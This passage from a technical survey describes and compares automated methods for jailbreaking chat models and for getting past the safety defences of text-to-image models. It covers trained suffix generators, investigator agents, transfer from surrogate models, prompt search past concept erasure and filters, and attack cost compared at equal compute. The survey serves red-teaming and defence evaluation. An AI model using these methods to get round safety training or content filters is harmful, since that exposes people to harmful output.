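2. The program trains AdvPrompter to write the suffixes that the search found, so its proposals are better in the next round.

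The search needs the target's log-probabilities but no gradients, so grey-box access is enough. Paulus and colleagues argue that gradients help little when the suffix has to make sense, because few tokens fit at each point.

Training AdvPrompter took about 16 hours on two A100s for targets with 7 billion weights, or 32 A100-hours. It then wrote each new suffix in one or two seconds. A separate GCG search takes 20.6 minutes per prompt on a single GPU, so AdvPrompter's total GPU time, including training, matches GCG's at about 94 prompts. AmpleGCG needs far more prompts to match GCG, because the search inside AdvPrompter's training loop uses much less compute than GCG.

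AdvPrompter succeeded on 33% of unseen test requests against Vicuna-7B with one suffix per request, and on 87.5% with ten. Against Llama 2, the figures were 1% and 8%. When Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter on suffixes for Vicuna-13B before training it on Llama 2, the ten-suffix rate on Llama 2 rose to 46%. A generator for a hard target may therefore need to train on an easier one first, because, as in reinforcement learning, training stalls when every attempt fails. All these rates count an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A stricter judge based on GPT-4 lowered the rates by 10 to 15% for both AdvPrompter and its rivals.

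### Investigator agents and later trained attackers

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train a model to work backwards from an answer to a prompt. Finding a prompt that produces a given answer is hard, but producing an answer from a given prompt is easy, so they use the easy direction to make training data:

1. Take a large set of ordinary prompts and record the target's answer to each.
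2. Swap the two, and train the investigator model to predict the prompt from the answer. Given an answer about teaching methods, it learns to write prompts about education.
3. Give the investigator answers it should try to obtain, such as harmful ones, and have it write several prompts for each. Train it to prefer the prompts that make the answer more probable.
4. Repeat the third step with a penalty on prompts that earlier versions would have written.

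Li and colleagues added the fourth step because the investigator otherwise tended to settle on one trick, a problem called mode collapse. It often learned to ask the target to repeat the desired text, which works but reveals little about the target. With the penalty, the reward for a prompt x and answer y becomes

log p(y | x) − λ log q(x | y),

where p is the target's probability of giving that answer, q is the probability that the earlier investigators would write that prompt, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A prompt that the earlier versions favoured now earns less, so the next version looks elsewhere. After learning to ask for repetition, for example, the investigator turned to prompts that open with a summary or a list of topics, which the answer then continues naturally.

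On a subset of AdvBench, the investigators succeeded on 100% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B and 98% with Llama-3.3-70B. The approach also works when the tester can describe the desired answer but not supply its text. One model proposes an answer that fits the description, then another writes a prompt for it. With this method, Li and colleagues got a model to state falsehoods in 85% of cases. Once trained, an investigator only has to write a prompt, so a new request takes little more compute than testing the result.

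In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended trained attackers to whole conversations. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model that writes several messages and reads the target's replies in between. Early versions of the attacker sent the same message repeatedly, so the researchers penalised overlap between turns. They also had the attacker write a short strategy before each message, which helped it explore more varied conversations.

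With a few thousand queries to the target for each task, an average of 45% of the attacker's test cases made models give up a correct answer when challenged, 19% exposed failures to remember and use earlier parts of the conversation, and 77% were successful jailbreaks. These are shares of all generated test cases, which is a stricter measure than an ASR that counts an attack as successful if any one of many attempts works. If training takes 3,000 queries, it uses about as many as 33 PAIR searches that each use all 90. A trained attacker could therefore save queries even on a fairly small test, though training its weights also takes computation that PAIR doesn't need.

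Huang and colleagues also compared this with attackers trained on existing records of conversations, a method that needs no new queries during training. In two of the three tasks, such an attacker had some success on goals it had not been trained for. Using one set of records for many goals reduces the number of queries per goal. For a single goal, however, learning directly from the target's replies used queries most efficiently.

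### From white-box search to black-box target

Transfer allows an attacker to use white-box methods against a closed model. The attacker runs the search on an open surrogate, which gives gradients and scores, and sends only the result to the target. The search doesn't use the target's replies, so account limits and query monitoring barely affect it.

Liao and Sun tried this with AmpleGCG. They collected suffixes from four open models related to Llama and tested 50 requests on OpenAI models from 2023 and early 2024. With 200 to 400 suffixes per request, the attack succeeded on 74 to 90% of requests with one version of GPT-3.5, 92 to 99% with a later version, and only 6 to 12% with GPT-4. A single universal suffix succeeded on 6%, 12% and 0% of requests, respectively. They checked the answers by hand, so judge errors are unlikely to explain the high rates. Success on one closed model was evidently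 a poor predictor of success on another, even from the same company.

In June 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG suffixes from a surrogate succeeded on 15% of HarmBench behaviours when transferred to a more recent model, Qwen3-8B. The paper's description of the set-up names the surrogate as a version of Tulu 3 with 8 billion weights, but its results name a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion. The difference matters because a search on the smaller model takes about one-sixteenth of the computation, and the smaller model comes from the same family as the target. The surrogate was probably the smaller model. Despite its low success rate, the transferred attack scored higher on the paper's measure of risk gained per unit of computation than direct GCG attacks on every model with 3 billion weights or more, except the version of Tulu 3 without safety training. That score would be hard to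 achieve with an 8-billion-weight surrogate.

If so, transfer takes less computation per success than attacking Qwen3-8B directly, whatever the direct attack's success rate. Transfer uses a sixteenth of the computation, so it needs to succeed only a sixteenth as often, and its 15% success rate is more than a sixteenth of 100%. But the success rate rose over the first few steps of the search and then levelled off, so further computation on the surrogate would probably not reach the remaining 85% of behaviours. Computation per success counts all successes equally, which suits an attacker who will accept any harmful answer but is misleading for a tester who needs to know about particular behaviours.

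Ehghaghi and colleagues ran their searches for only ten steps. The attacks might transfer better with a longer search, several surrogate models or a universal objective. Paulus and colleagues note that suffixes optimised on many requests transfer much better than suffixes optimised on one, presumably because they rely less on the details of a single prompt.

Transfer is more dangerous when the attacker knows which model the target came from. Many companies fine-tune a public model on their own data and keep the result private. Tan and colleagues reported in December 2025 that prompts transfer best to a fine-tuned model from its own parent. They assume the attacker has the parent's weights but can't query the private model before the attack, and they count a transfer as successful only if the prompt works on both models.

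Tan and colleagues also found that the parent's internal states contain information about which prompts will transfer. An attacker can fine-tune several versions of the parent on unrelated data, see which jailbreaks still work on them, and train a linear classifier to recognise those jailbreaks from the parent's internal states. Their attack steers the search towards prompts that the classifier predicts will transfer, which raised the success rate on the private versions. A company that fine-tunes an open model should therefore expect attackers to have something close to white-box access to the fine-tuned version, even if nobody outside sees its weights. Tan and colleagues also used the same signals to build a defence.

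Trained attackers, like fixed prompts, can transfer to other models. In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained attackers against copies of four open models, then tested them on the models they had not been trained against. They rewarded both natural-sounding text and harmful output, and found that raising one reward gradually lowered the other. Across the models, the attackers drew out unsafe text between 22% and 76% of the time. But these models were continuing a passage of text and had no chat training to make them refuse, so the result doesn't show that transferred attackers can overcome safety training.

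### What a reused attack can miss

A universal suffix tests a single weakness. If the developer blocks that suffix, its success rate drops to zero, although a new search might find another just as good. Generators produce more varied suffixes. Liao and Sun found that turning one AmpleGCG suffix into another took 70 single-character edits on average, compared with 28 for suffixes from separate searches. None of AmpleGCG's suffixes appeared among the candidates that GCG had tried. But two meaningless strings can differ in nearly every character and still exploit the same weakness. The collapse that Li and colleagues observed suggests that a trained attacker with a high success rate may be repeating one kind of attack.

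Relying on one universal search can also ruin a whole test, whereas a failed separate search affects only one behaviour. One of Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's universal suffixes for Qwen3-8B succeeded on 1 of 100 requests. The same method with a slightly different target opening produced a suffix that succeeded on 57%. The confidence interval for 100 behaviours doesn't cover this risk, because it describes how well one suffix works, not how well another run would do. A tester should therefore optimise several universal suffixes. With five, the break-even calculated from Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's simpler searches rises to between 83 and 167 prompts, if each separate search runs only once.

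A low average loss can also hide a failure on the worst behaviour. The search for a universal suffix will accept a change that helps with twenty requests and makes one harder, even if that one is the most dangerous. A separate search is still better for a single behaviour, but it can start from a reused attack. Paulus and colleagues suggest starting GCG from AdvPrompter's output to speed it up.

Reused attacks also go out of date. Huang and colleagues found that fixed conversation tests published in February 2024 caught almost no failures in models released within the following year, though the attacker they trained still found failures. Attack generators can go out of date too. When Paulus and colleagues trained target models to refuse AdvPrompter's suffixes, the models became more robust to AdvPrompter.

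If a developer rebuilds the attack for each version, reuse saves compute only when the number of behaviours per version exceeds the break-even. For 200 behaviours on each of five versions, finding a new universal suffix for each version would take 20 to 30 A100-hours at Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's speeds, while separate searches would take 180 to 240. Training AdvPrompter five times would take about 160 hours, compared with 340 for separate searches at Paulus and colleagues' speed. But collecting AmpleGCG's training data five times would take about 2,700 hours, more than twice the 1,220 hours that Liao and Sun's separate searches would need. Continuing to train an existing generator on each new version could take much less compute, as long as the new version still fails often enough for the generator to learn from it.

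## Text-to-image models

Testers of text-to-image models also have to choose between searching separately for each prompt and training a reusable attacker. The computation required is different, because a chat model's refusal usually shows in its first few words, whereas most attacks on image models have to generate a whole picture before they can score a prompt. Developers combine several kinds of defence, and an attack that defeats one may fail completely against another.

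### The parts an attack can use

The attacks in this section target diffusion models, mainly versions of the open-weight Stable Diffusion. A text encoder first converts the prompt into embeddings. The program then starts from random noise and refines it, often in 25 or 30 steps. At each step, a denoising network uses the embeddings to predict the noise in the current image, and the program removes some of it. Finally, a decoder converts the result into pixels.

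To train the network, developers add known noise to a picture and adjust the weights until the network can predict it. The loss is

‖ε − ε_θ(z, c, t)‖²,

where ε is the added noise, z is the noisy picture in compressed form, c is the prompt's embeddings, t is the step, and ε_θ is the prediction of a network with weights θ. The bars and the square mean squaring every difference and adding them up. An attacker who has the weights can get a gradient from a loss like this after a single denoising step, without generating a finished picture.

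Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it stops producing a particular kind of image. *DREAM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method CA, which trains the model to treat "a nude person" as if the prompt were "person". ESD retrains the denoising network, Receler adds small trained parts to it, and AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder. SLD leaves the weights unchanged and steers each denoising step away from unsafe content. SLD-MAX and SLD-STRONG are two of its settings.

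Filters work outside the model. An input filter checks the prompt against a list of words or with a classifier, and an output filter checks the finished image. If either blocks the request, the user gets no picture. A model with an erased concept always returns a picture, but it may be harmless, so getting past a filter isn't enough for an attack to succeed. In *GenBreak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) sent the image service Leonardo.Ai 100 prompts from an older method, ART, that were meant to produce nudity. The service returned pictures for 89 of them, but only six prompts produced the intended content.

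### What the per-prompt methods optimise

P4D, which Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting4Debugging*, introduced, makes a protected model imitate an unprotected one. One search goes as follows:

1. Give the unprotected model a prompt P that makes it produce the forbidden content.
2. Add noise to the resulting picture.
3. Have both models predict the noise, the unprotected one from P and the protected one from an adversarial prompt P*.
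4. Change P* to bring the two predictions closer together, and return to the second step.

The loss is

‖ε_θ(z, P, t) − ε_θ′(z, P*, t)‖²,

where θ′ stands for the protected model's weights. If the two predictions matched at every step, both models would turn the same noise into the same picture. P4D updates the prompt with PEZ, which keeps a soft and a hard version of it. The search takes 3,000 steps, and every 50 steps it generates a picture to see whether the prompt has improved.

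A search takes 20 to 30 minutes on two A5000 GPUs, so 200 behaviours would take 67 to 100 hours. Chin and colleagues ran two versions of the search. One generates a new 16-token prompt, and the other inserts a token after every third token of the original.

UnlearnDiffAtk also uses gradients through the denoising network, but does not need a second model's predictions. It adds random noise to an unsafe picture and searches for a prompt that makes the protected model predict that noise correctly. Chin and colleagues tested a similar objective using PEZ. Against ESD, it succeeded on 27% of prompts, compared with 51% for P4D's 16-token version, so matching an unprotected model's predictions seems to help.

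Ring-A-Bell searches for prompts using a text encoder, without the denoising network. It extracts an embedding for an unsafe concept and combines it with a prompt's embedding. A genetic algorithm then looks for tokens whose embedding is close to the combined one. The search needs no gradients or image generation. It can also run on a public encoder instead of the target model's own, which makes it a transfer attack.

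A drawback of Ring-A-Bell is that it doesn't check whether a filter will reject its prompts. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, ran it on three sets of 100 sexual prompts, with 3,000 iterations per prompt. A text classifier blocked all of the resulting strings, but let through 10 to 15% of the original, readable prompts.

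### How much the gradient adds

P4D's success rates should be compared with a baseline, because almost any change to a prompt may make a protected model fail. Chin and colleagues used only prompts that had produced unsafe pictures on the unprotected model and safe ones on the protected model. They generated three pictures for each new prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one was unsafe. On ESD, shuffling the words of the original prompt succeeded 11% of the time, far less often than P4D. On SLD-MAX, it succeeded 28% of the time, slightly more often than P4D's 16-token version, which succeeded 26% of the time.

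SLD's steering interfered with the search. When Chin and colleagues switched it off while optimising the prompt and back on for the test, the success rate rose from 26% to 41%, and on SLD-STRONG from 34% to 50%. They compare this interference with defences in image classification that hide useful gradients without removing the weakness. Testers with full access can switch the defence off during the search, unlike customers of a closed service.

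The prompts P4D found were fairly reliable. Chin and colleagues tried each successful prompt with ten new random seeds, which change the noise the model starts from. On average, seven of the ten pictures were unsafe on ESD and nearly all ten were unsafe on SLD-STRONG.

They also compared P4D with a black-box method from 2023, Advprompt, which uses no gradients from the target and is unrelated to AdvPrompter. They optimised only ten prompts for each combination of target and content:

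| Target and content | P4D | Advprompt |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, nudity | 90% | 10% |
| SLD-MAX, nudity | 80% | 10% |
| SLD-STRONG, nudity | 100% | 20% |
| Negative prompts, nudity | 30% | 40% |
| SLD-MAX, all unsafe categories | 90% | 20% |
| ESD, cars | 100% | 50% |
| ESD, French horns | 40% | 30% |

A negative prompt tells the model what to leave out. Researchers had erased cars and French horns, both harmless objects, from models to test the erasure technique. Advprompt took three to five hours per prompt, so P4D was faster as well as more successful in six of the seven comparisons. With only ten prompts, the differences for negative prompts and French horns are not meaningful.

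The comparison is also weak evidence about black-box methods in general. Chin and colleagues started Advprompt from a bare template naming the concept, and they acknowledge that this may have been a poor choice for a concept as abstract as nudity. A search stalls when nearly every attempt fails, and later black-box methods avoid this by using a language model to propose prompts.

### APT: beam search, then fine-tuning

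*AutoPrompt* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called AutoPrompT, or APT, which is unrelated to the 2020 gradient method AutoPrompt. APT trains a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to add a suffix of up to 15 tokens to a harmless prompt. It needs only the target model's images, so black-box access is enough, at least for models that always return an image.

Training alternates between searching for good suffixes and teaching the language model to write them. For each training prompt, the search works like this:

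1. The language model proposes 12 possible first tokens. The target generates a picture for each, and the program keeps the four with the best scores.
2. The language model proposes 12 next tokens for each of the four suffixes. The target generates 48 pictures, and the program again keeps the best four.
3. The program repeats the second step until the suffixes have 15 tokens, then saves the best one.

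The score rises when the picture resembles a randomly chosen unsafe image or a list of unsafe words, as measured by CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same embedding space. It falls when a second language model assigns the suffix a low probability, which keeps the text readable enough to pass a perplexity filter. The program also penalises tokens that form or resemble words on a banned list. After each batch of searches, it fine-tunes the language model on the most successful suffixes.

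At one picture per candidate, each training prompt takes

12 + 14 × 48 = 684 pictures.

If each picture takes 25 denoising steps, as in P4D's tests, APT needs 17,100 passes through the denoising network for each training prompt. A complete P4D attack needs about 13,500. Each of its 3,000 search steps takes one forward pass through the unprotected model and the equivalent of three through the protected one, and the 60 check pictures add 1,500 more. APT therefore saves computation only if the tester attacks more prompts than were used for training.

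### What APT's results show

Liu and colleagues trained and tested APT on separate prompts and compared it with three per-prompt methods on four protected models. They also tested parts of APT alone. One of these parts is a short phrase, written by hand for each category of harm, that APT inserts between the prompt and the suffix. The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded:

| Method | Nudity: ESD | Nudity: SLD-MAX | Nudity: Receler | Nudity: AdvUnlearn | Violence: ESD | Violence: SLD-MAX | Violence: Receler | Violence: AdvUnlearn |
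|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 18.5 | 52.0 | 16.5 | 3.0 | 52.4 | 28.5 | 37.1 | 35.1 |
| P4D, either version | 41.5 | 62.5 | **41.5** | 9.5 | 67.9 | **31.0** | **67.2** | 60.8 |
| Phrase only | 32.0 | 6.5 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 27.4 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 37.1 |
| Untrained language model | 13.5 | 17.0 | 15.5 | 5.0 | 28.6 | 15.7 | 27.6 | 29.9 |
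| Untrained language model with phrase | 25.0 | 39.0 | 26.0 | 8.5 | 40.5 | 19.4 | 36.2 | 35.1 |
| APT without phrase | 17.0 | 18.5 | 15.5 | 2.0 | 32.1 | 16.5 | 30.2 | 30.9 |
| APT | **61.5** | **70.5** | 36.5 | **30.5** | **73.8** | 20.7 | 44.0 | **66.0** |

Liu and colleagues write that APT has the highest success rate by a significant margin. It leads in five of the eight columns, while P4D leads for nudity on Receler and for violence on SLD-MAX and Receler. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 200 prompts for nudity and roughly 80 to 240 for violence. At those sizes, only four of the differences between APT and P4D are clearly larger than chance would produce. APT leads in two of these (nudity on ESD and AdvUnlearn) and P4D in the other two (violence on SLD-MAX and Receler).

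APT depends heavily on the hand-written phrase, and without it does about as well as a language model with no training. On Receler, the phrase alone succeeds on 30.5% of nudity prompts, so training adds only six points. Training adds much more on ESD and SLD-MAX, but only in combination with the phrase. Part of this apparently automated attack is therefore a universal attack that a person wrote.

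A word filter also affected every number in the table. Liu and colleagues counted any prompt containing a word from their banned list as a failure, whichever method produced it, but only APT had been trained to avoid those words. The filter blocked an average of 97% of Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, so its scores of 1 or 2% are almost no evidence of whether its prompts can produce unsafe images. The filter blocked 11% of P4D's prompts, which is too few to explain the 20-point gap on ESD. When Liu and colleagues removed the penalty for banned words from APT, the filter blocked 87% of its prompts, and its success rate on ESD fell from 61.5% to 9.5%. A version of P4D that excluded banned words from its search would be a fairer comparison.

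P4D also had an advantage, because a prompt counted as a success if either of its two versions worked. Liu and colleagues' stated rule counts a prompt as successful if none of its three pictures is unsafe, which would reward harmless output. This is presumably a misprint, since they say they follow Chin and colleagues, who required at least one unsafe picture.

### Is APT a thousand times faster?

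According to a figure caption in the APT paper, the method generates prompts "nearly three orders of magnitude faster" than earlier methods. This is plausible if it refers only to writing a suffix after training. A thousandth of P4D's 20 to 30 minutes is one to two seconds, which is a reasonable time for a language model of this size to write 15 tokens.

APT's thousandfold speedup over P4D can't include training. At 25 minutes per prompt, P4D would need 83 hours for 200 prompts, and a thousandth of that is five minutes. Generating the 684 pictures for a single APT training prompt would take 11 minutes at one picture per second. APT also has to learn from each target's pictures, and Liu and colleagues evaluated four protected models and two categories of harm. The speed therefore benefits a tester who wants many prompts for one model.

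### DREAM learns a distribution of prompts

Li and colleagues object to per-prompt search because each run starts afresh and may end with a prompt much like the last one. Their method, DREAM, instead trains a language model to produce a whole range of prompts that work on a given target. It minimises the average, over the prompts x that the language model writes, of

E_align(x) + λE_div(x) + (1/β) log p(x).

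The first term falls as the image comes closer to a written description of the harmful concept. The second is the average similarity between prompts, and the third penalises the language model for concentrating on a few prompts. The constants λ and β set the balance between the terms. With only the first term as the energy, 91% of prompts succeeded on CA, but they were very similar. Adding the similarity penalty reduced the success rate to 76% and made the prompts considerably more varied.

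Li and colleagues assume that the tester owns the model and has its gradients, yet DREAM doesn't use them. The score depends on the finished picture, so an exact gradient would have to pass back through every denoising step. Each step produces about 2.3 GB of intermediate results per picture. With 30 steps and a batch of 32 pictures, that comes to 2.2 TB, far more than any single GPU can hold. P4D avoids this problem by comparing predictions at one step at a time. DREAM avoids it by estimating the gradient from scores:

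g = [L(θ + εΔ) − L(θ − εΔ)] / 2ε × Δ.

Here L is the loss, θ is the language model's weights, Δ is a random direction and ε is a small number. The program moves all the weights slightly in that direction, measures the loss, does the same in the opposite direction, and uses the difference to set the direction of the update. These estimates are noisy, so Li and colleagues average several of them early in training and combine later ones with the accumulated earlier estimates. With the plain formula, the success rate on CA was 46% instead of 76%.

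Training DREAM takes about 300 steps and 12 hours on A100s. The batch size and the schedule of estimates imply that it uses roughly 22,000 images, about as many as APT's search uses for 32 training prompts. Once trained, DREAM can generate over 1,000 working prompts in about five minutes. The table compares success rates for sexual images, again counting a prompt as successful if at least one of three images was unsafe. FLIRT is a black-box method in which a language model rewrites prompts using feedback, and UCE, SafeGen and RECE are further erasure methods.

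| Defence | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | FLIRT | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 52% | 36% | 26% | 76% |
| ESD | 43% | 21% | 17% | 72% |
| UCE | 24% | 25% | 49% | 89% |
| SafeGen | 62% | 56% | 10% | 82% |
| RECE | 16% | 14% | 11% | 91% |
| Image filter supplied with Stable Diffusion | 40% | 36% | 27% | 65% |
| Text classifier | 4% | 48% | 9% | 62% |
| Filter for banned words and gibberish | 0% | 8% | 45% | 67% |

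Li and colleagues write that DREAM exceeds 79% on every model, but their table shows 72% for ESD and 76% for CA. DREAM still scores highest in every row. P4D works reasonably well against several erased models but fails completely against the gibberish filter, which rejects its unreadable prompts.

Li and colleagues found that DREAM took less time than P4D to collect as few as 50 working prompts, even counting DREAM's training. DREAM was faster than FLIRT, which needs no training, only when collecting more than about 500 prompts.

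DREAM also differs from P4D in that, like GBRT, it searches for any prompts that lead to a given kind of harm. Its success rate is therefore a share of the prompts it generates, not of a fixed list of behaviours. A developer who wants thousands of examples for safety training may prefer this approach.

### GenBreak and PromptTune

GenBreak trains a much smaller attacker, the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples that included the best results of 10,000 attempts per category against Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for harmful pictures, passing the filters, avoiding sensitive words and variety. This second stage took about 60 hours on one A100 for each combination of target and category, the same time as 120 to 180 P4D searches.

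"Grey-box" access here means that the attacker sees the picture even when a filter has blocked it, not that the attacker sees output probabilities. A developer can arrange this for its own system, but a customer can't.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1 with three filters, 61% of GenBreak's nudity prompts, 90% of its violence prompts and 85% of its hate prompts passed the filters and produced a harmful picture at the first attempt. When the attacker was rewarded only for harmful pictures, it repeated a few prompts full of obvious words. Its nudity pictures scored slightly higher for harm than GenBreak's, but fewer than 1% of its prompts got a harmful picture past the filters. GenBreak's rates may be somewhat too high, because the same classifiers supplied the reward and judged the final pictures. DREAM used different models for training and judging, and 30 volunteers confirmed that it found more working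 prompts than the three rival methods they rated.

In PromptTune, by Jiang and colleagues, a language model (Mistral-7B) writes two versions of each unsafe prompt, and the protected model generates a picture from each. If at least one version gets past the defence and its picture matches the original request, PromptTune records which version did better. It then trains the language model to make the better version more probable and the worse one less so. Against a text classifier, the language model's rewrites passed 23 to 29% of the time before training and 70 to 83% afterwards. Training only on the better versions gave 13 to 32%, so the improvement depended on including the worse ones.

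These rates measure how often prompts get past a filter, so they are weaker evidence of harmful output than GenBreak's figures. For models with an erased concept, Jiang and colleagues measured how closely the picture matched the unsafe prompt. With MACE, another erasure method, the average similarity rose only from 0.231 to 0.242 on one of the three data sets, and from 0.258 to 0.260 on another. PromptTune appears to evade filters well but to have little effect on MACE.

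The four trained attackers differ both in what they need and in what they count:

| Method | Pictures needed for training | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| APT | 684 for each training prompt | At least one of three pictures is unsafe |
| DREAM | About 22,000 | At least one of three pictures is unsafe |
| GenBreak | 10,000 per category, plus those for reinforcement learning | The only picture passes the filters and is unsafe |
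| PromptTune | About 132,000 | The prompt or picture passes the filter |

PromptTune needs 132,000 training queries for one defence, because it uses two pictures for each of its 66,000 training prompts. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge these initial queries, though they call the attack "query-free" because it needs no more once training ends. They also used its prompts as starting points for SneakyPrompt, a per-prompt black-box method that replaces sensitive words and learns from the target's responses. This cut SneakyPrompt's queries from 7.5 to 2.8 per prompt, averaged over five defences and three data sets. At that rate, the savings would offset the training queries only after about 28,000 prompts. PromptTune's greater benefit is that it makes SneakyPrompt more successful. Against the text classifier on one data set, the share of prompts that got through rose from 51% to 96%.

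### Transfer between image models

Prompts transfer better from a strongly protected model to a weakly protected one than the other way round. Liu and colleagues tested APT's successful prompts for each model on the other three. Prompts found on AdvUnlearn, the hardest of the four to attack for nudity, worked in 64 to 77% of attempts on the other models, while prompts found on those models worked on AdvUnlearn only about 10% of the time. Chin and colleagues saw the same pattern with ESD, which had given the best protection before the attack. Of P4D's 16-token prompts for ESD, 95% also worked on SLD-MAX, but only 18% of those for SLD-MAX worked on ESD. A tester who has to use a surrogate should therefore choose a well-defended one, even though the search will succeed less often.

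Several teams have tried their prompts on commercial services. Chin and colleagues selected P4D prompts that had worked on all four of their open models. In March 2024, these prompts succeeded on 31% of attempts with Midjourney and 9% with DALL·E 3. Li and colleagues sent DREAM's prompts for sexual and violent images to the same two services and had people judge the pictures, finding success rates of 36% and 32%. In the same test, MMA-Diffusion, which searches for each prompt with gradients from a public text encoder, reached 18% and 7%. The two studies used different prompts and content on different dates, so their results don't show that DREAM transfers better than P4D.

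GenBreak's results vary widely between services. With one attempt per prompt, its nudity prompts succeeded 70% of the time on Leonardo.Ai, 47% on Stability AI's service and 30% on fal.ai. CRT, an older trained attacker, produced hateful images on fal.ai more often than GenBreak did, succeeding 90% of the time compared with GenBreak's 75%. CRT relies on obvious keywords, but fal.ai returned a picture for every one of CRT's hate prompts, so GenBreak's training in avoiding sensitive words gave it no advantage there.

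A trained attacker can also move to a new target as a whole. Li and colleagues took the language model that DREAM had trained on CA and used it on other defences, first unchanged and then after 50 more training steps, a sixth of the usual number:

| New target | Unchanged | After 50 more steps | Trained from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 57% | 69% | 72% |
| UCE | 77% | 86% | 89% |
| RECE | 76% | 83% | 91% |
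| Image filter supplied with Stable Diffusion | 41% | 48% | 65% |

If the time per step stays the same, the 50 steps take about two hours. A trained attacker is therefore much more useful to a developer who tests successive versions of a model than the time needed to train a new one suggests. Reusing the attacker saves the most time when the new version has the same kind of defence. The attacker had learned to get around an erased concept, and 50 steps were not enough to teach it to avoid an image filter as well.

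## White-box and black-box attacks compared at equal compute

Papers that compare attacks often allow each one the same number of steps or queries. This favours GCG, because each of its steps tests hundreds of candidate suffixes. On a target model with 8 billion weights, one GCG step at the usual settings takes about 17 times as much computation as one step of PAIR. The definition of a query is also unclear. A 500-step GCG search makes no queries if the attacker runs it on a private copy of the model, 500 if each new suffix counts as one, and 256,000 if every candidate does.

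Black-box methods are hard to compare with one another for a similar reason. According to *Fair ASR* (2026), researchers usually test each method with its own budget, so a higher success rate may only mean that the method made more calls to the target.

### Success plotted against computation

In *Risk Under Pressure* (June 2026), Ehghaghi and colleagues draw what they call a risk-compute curve. They limit an attack to a certain number of steps and record its success rate and the average computation per behaviour, then raise the limit and repeat, up to ten steps. An attack stops as soon as it succeeds, but the average includes the behaviours on which it failed.

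Suppose each step uses 10 units of compute, and an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 behaviours at the first step and another 30 at the second. With a limit of one step, the success rate is 30% and the average compute is 10 units. With a limit of two, 30 behaviours take 10 units and the other 70 take 20, so the success rate is 60% and the average compute is 17 units. The study's main summary figure, compute to 50% risk, is the average compute at the lowest step limit where the success rate reaches 50%, which is 17 units in this example.

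The study covers ten models, though one was tested only with GCG suffixes transferred from a surrogate. Four of the others are stages in the training of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights. The base model has had no safety training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to imitate good answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and a last stage (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk on HarmBench in TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs), with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

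| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Tulu 3, SFT | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, DPO | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Tulu 3, RLVR | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
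| Qwen3-4B | Not reached (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

Wherever all three attacks reached 50%, GCG needed the most computation and templates the least. Against the DPO version of Tulu 3, templates reached 50% with half as much computation as PAIR, but after ten steps PAIR had succeeded on more behaviours. Templates would therefore suit an attacker who wants any harmful answer, while PAIR would suit a tester who wants to elicit as many of the listed behaviours as possible.

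Among the versions of Tulu 3 with safety training, the one after SFT was the hardest to attack with every method. The two later training stages made the model easier to attack, so a developer who tests only the final version may not notice that an earlier one was safer.

The developers of Qwen3-4B-SafeRL used reinforcement learning to make Qwen3-4B safer. After this training, PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this happened because the safety training used attacks written in natural language, which GCG's suffixes don't resemble. A tester using only PAIR and one using only GCG would have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model had become safer.

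A single figure per model also hides differences between types of harm. With templates, the compute needed to reach 50% risk on the SafeRL model varied about fivefold, from the least for cybercrime to the most for harassment. On cybercrime, illegal activities, and chemical and biological topics, the attack gained more success per FLOP against the SafeRL model than against the original.

The researchers repeated everything on the 100 behaviours of JailbreakBench and got nearly the same ranking of models for each attack, with rank correlations of 0.96 or more. This suggests that the rankings don't depend much on the choice of behaviours, although the two sets overlap. The repeat can't reveal problems with the judge or the ten-step limit, because both stayed the same.

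### Where GCG's extra cost comes from

PAIR's published total for the base version of Tulu 3 is less than one step should require by the study's own formulas, and the totals for the other two attacks are also too low. At the text lengths stated in the paper, one step takes about 246 TFLOPs for GCG and 36 for templates, roughly four times the published 59 and 9. PAIR's shortfall is similar if its attacker model processes 800 tokens per step. A token is about four characters of English, so the error may come from confusing tokens with characters. The comparisons between attacks still hold because all three totals are too low by about the same factor.

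By those formulas, a GCG step with 128 candidates takes about five times as much computation as a PAIR step on a model of this size. Against the DPO version, GCG needed six and a half times as much computation as PAIR overall, mostly because each step took more computation and only slightly because it needed more steps.

The gap in price widens with the size of the target, because PAIR's attacker model and judge stay the same size. The formulas give these costs per step:

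| Weights in the target | GCG, 128 candidates | PAIR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 45 TFLOPs | 44 TFLOPs | 1 |
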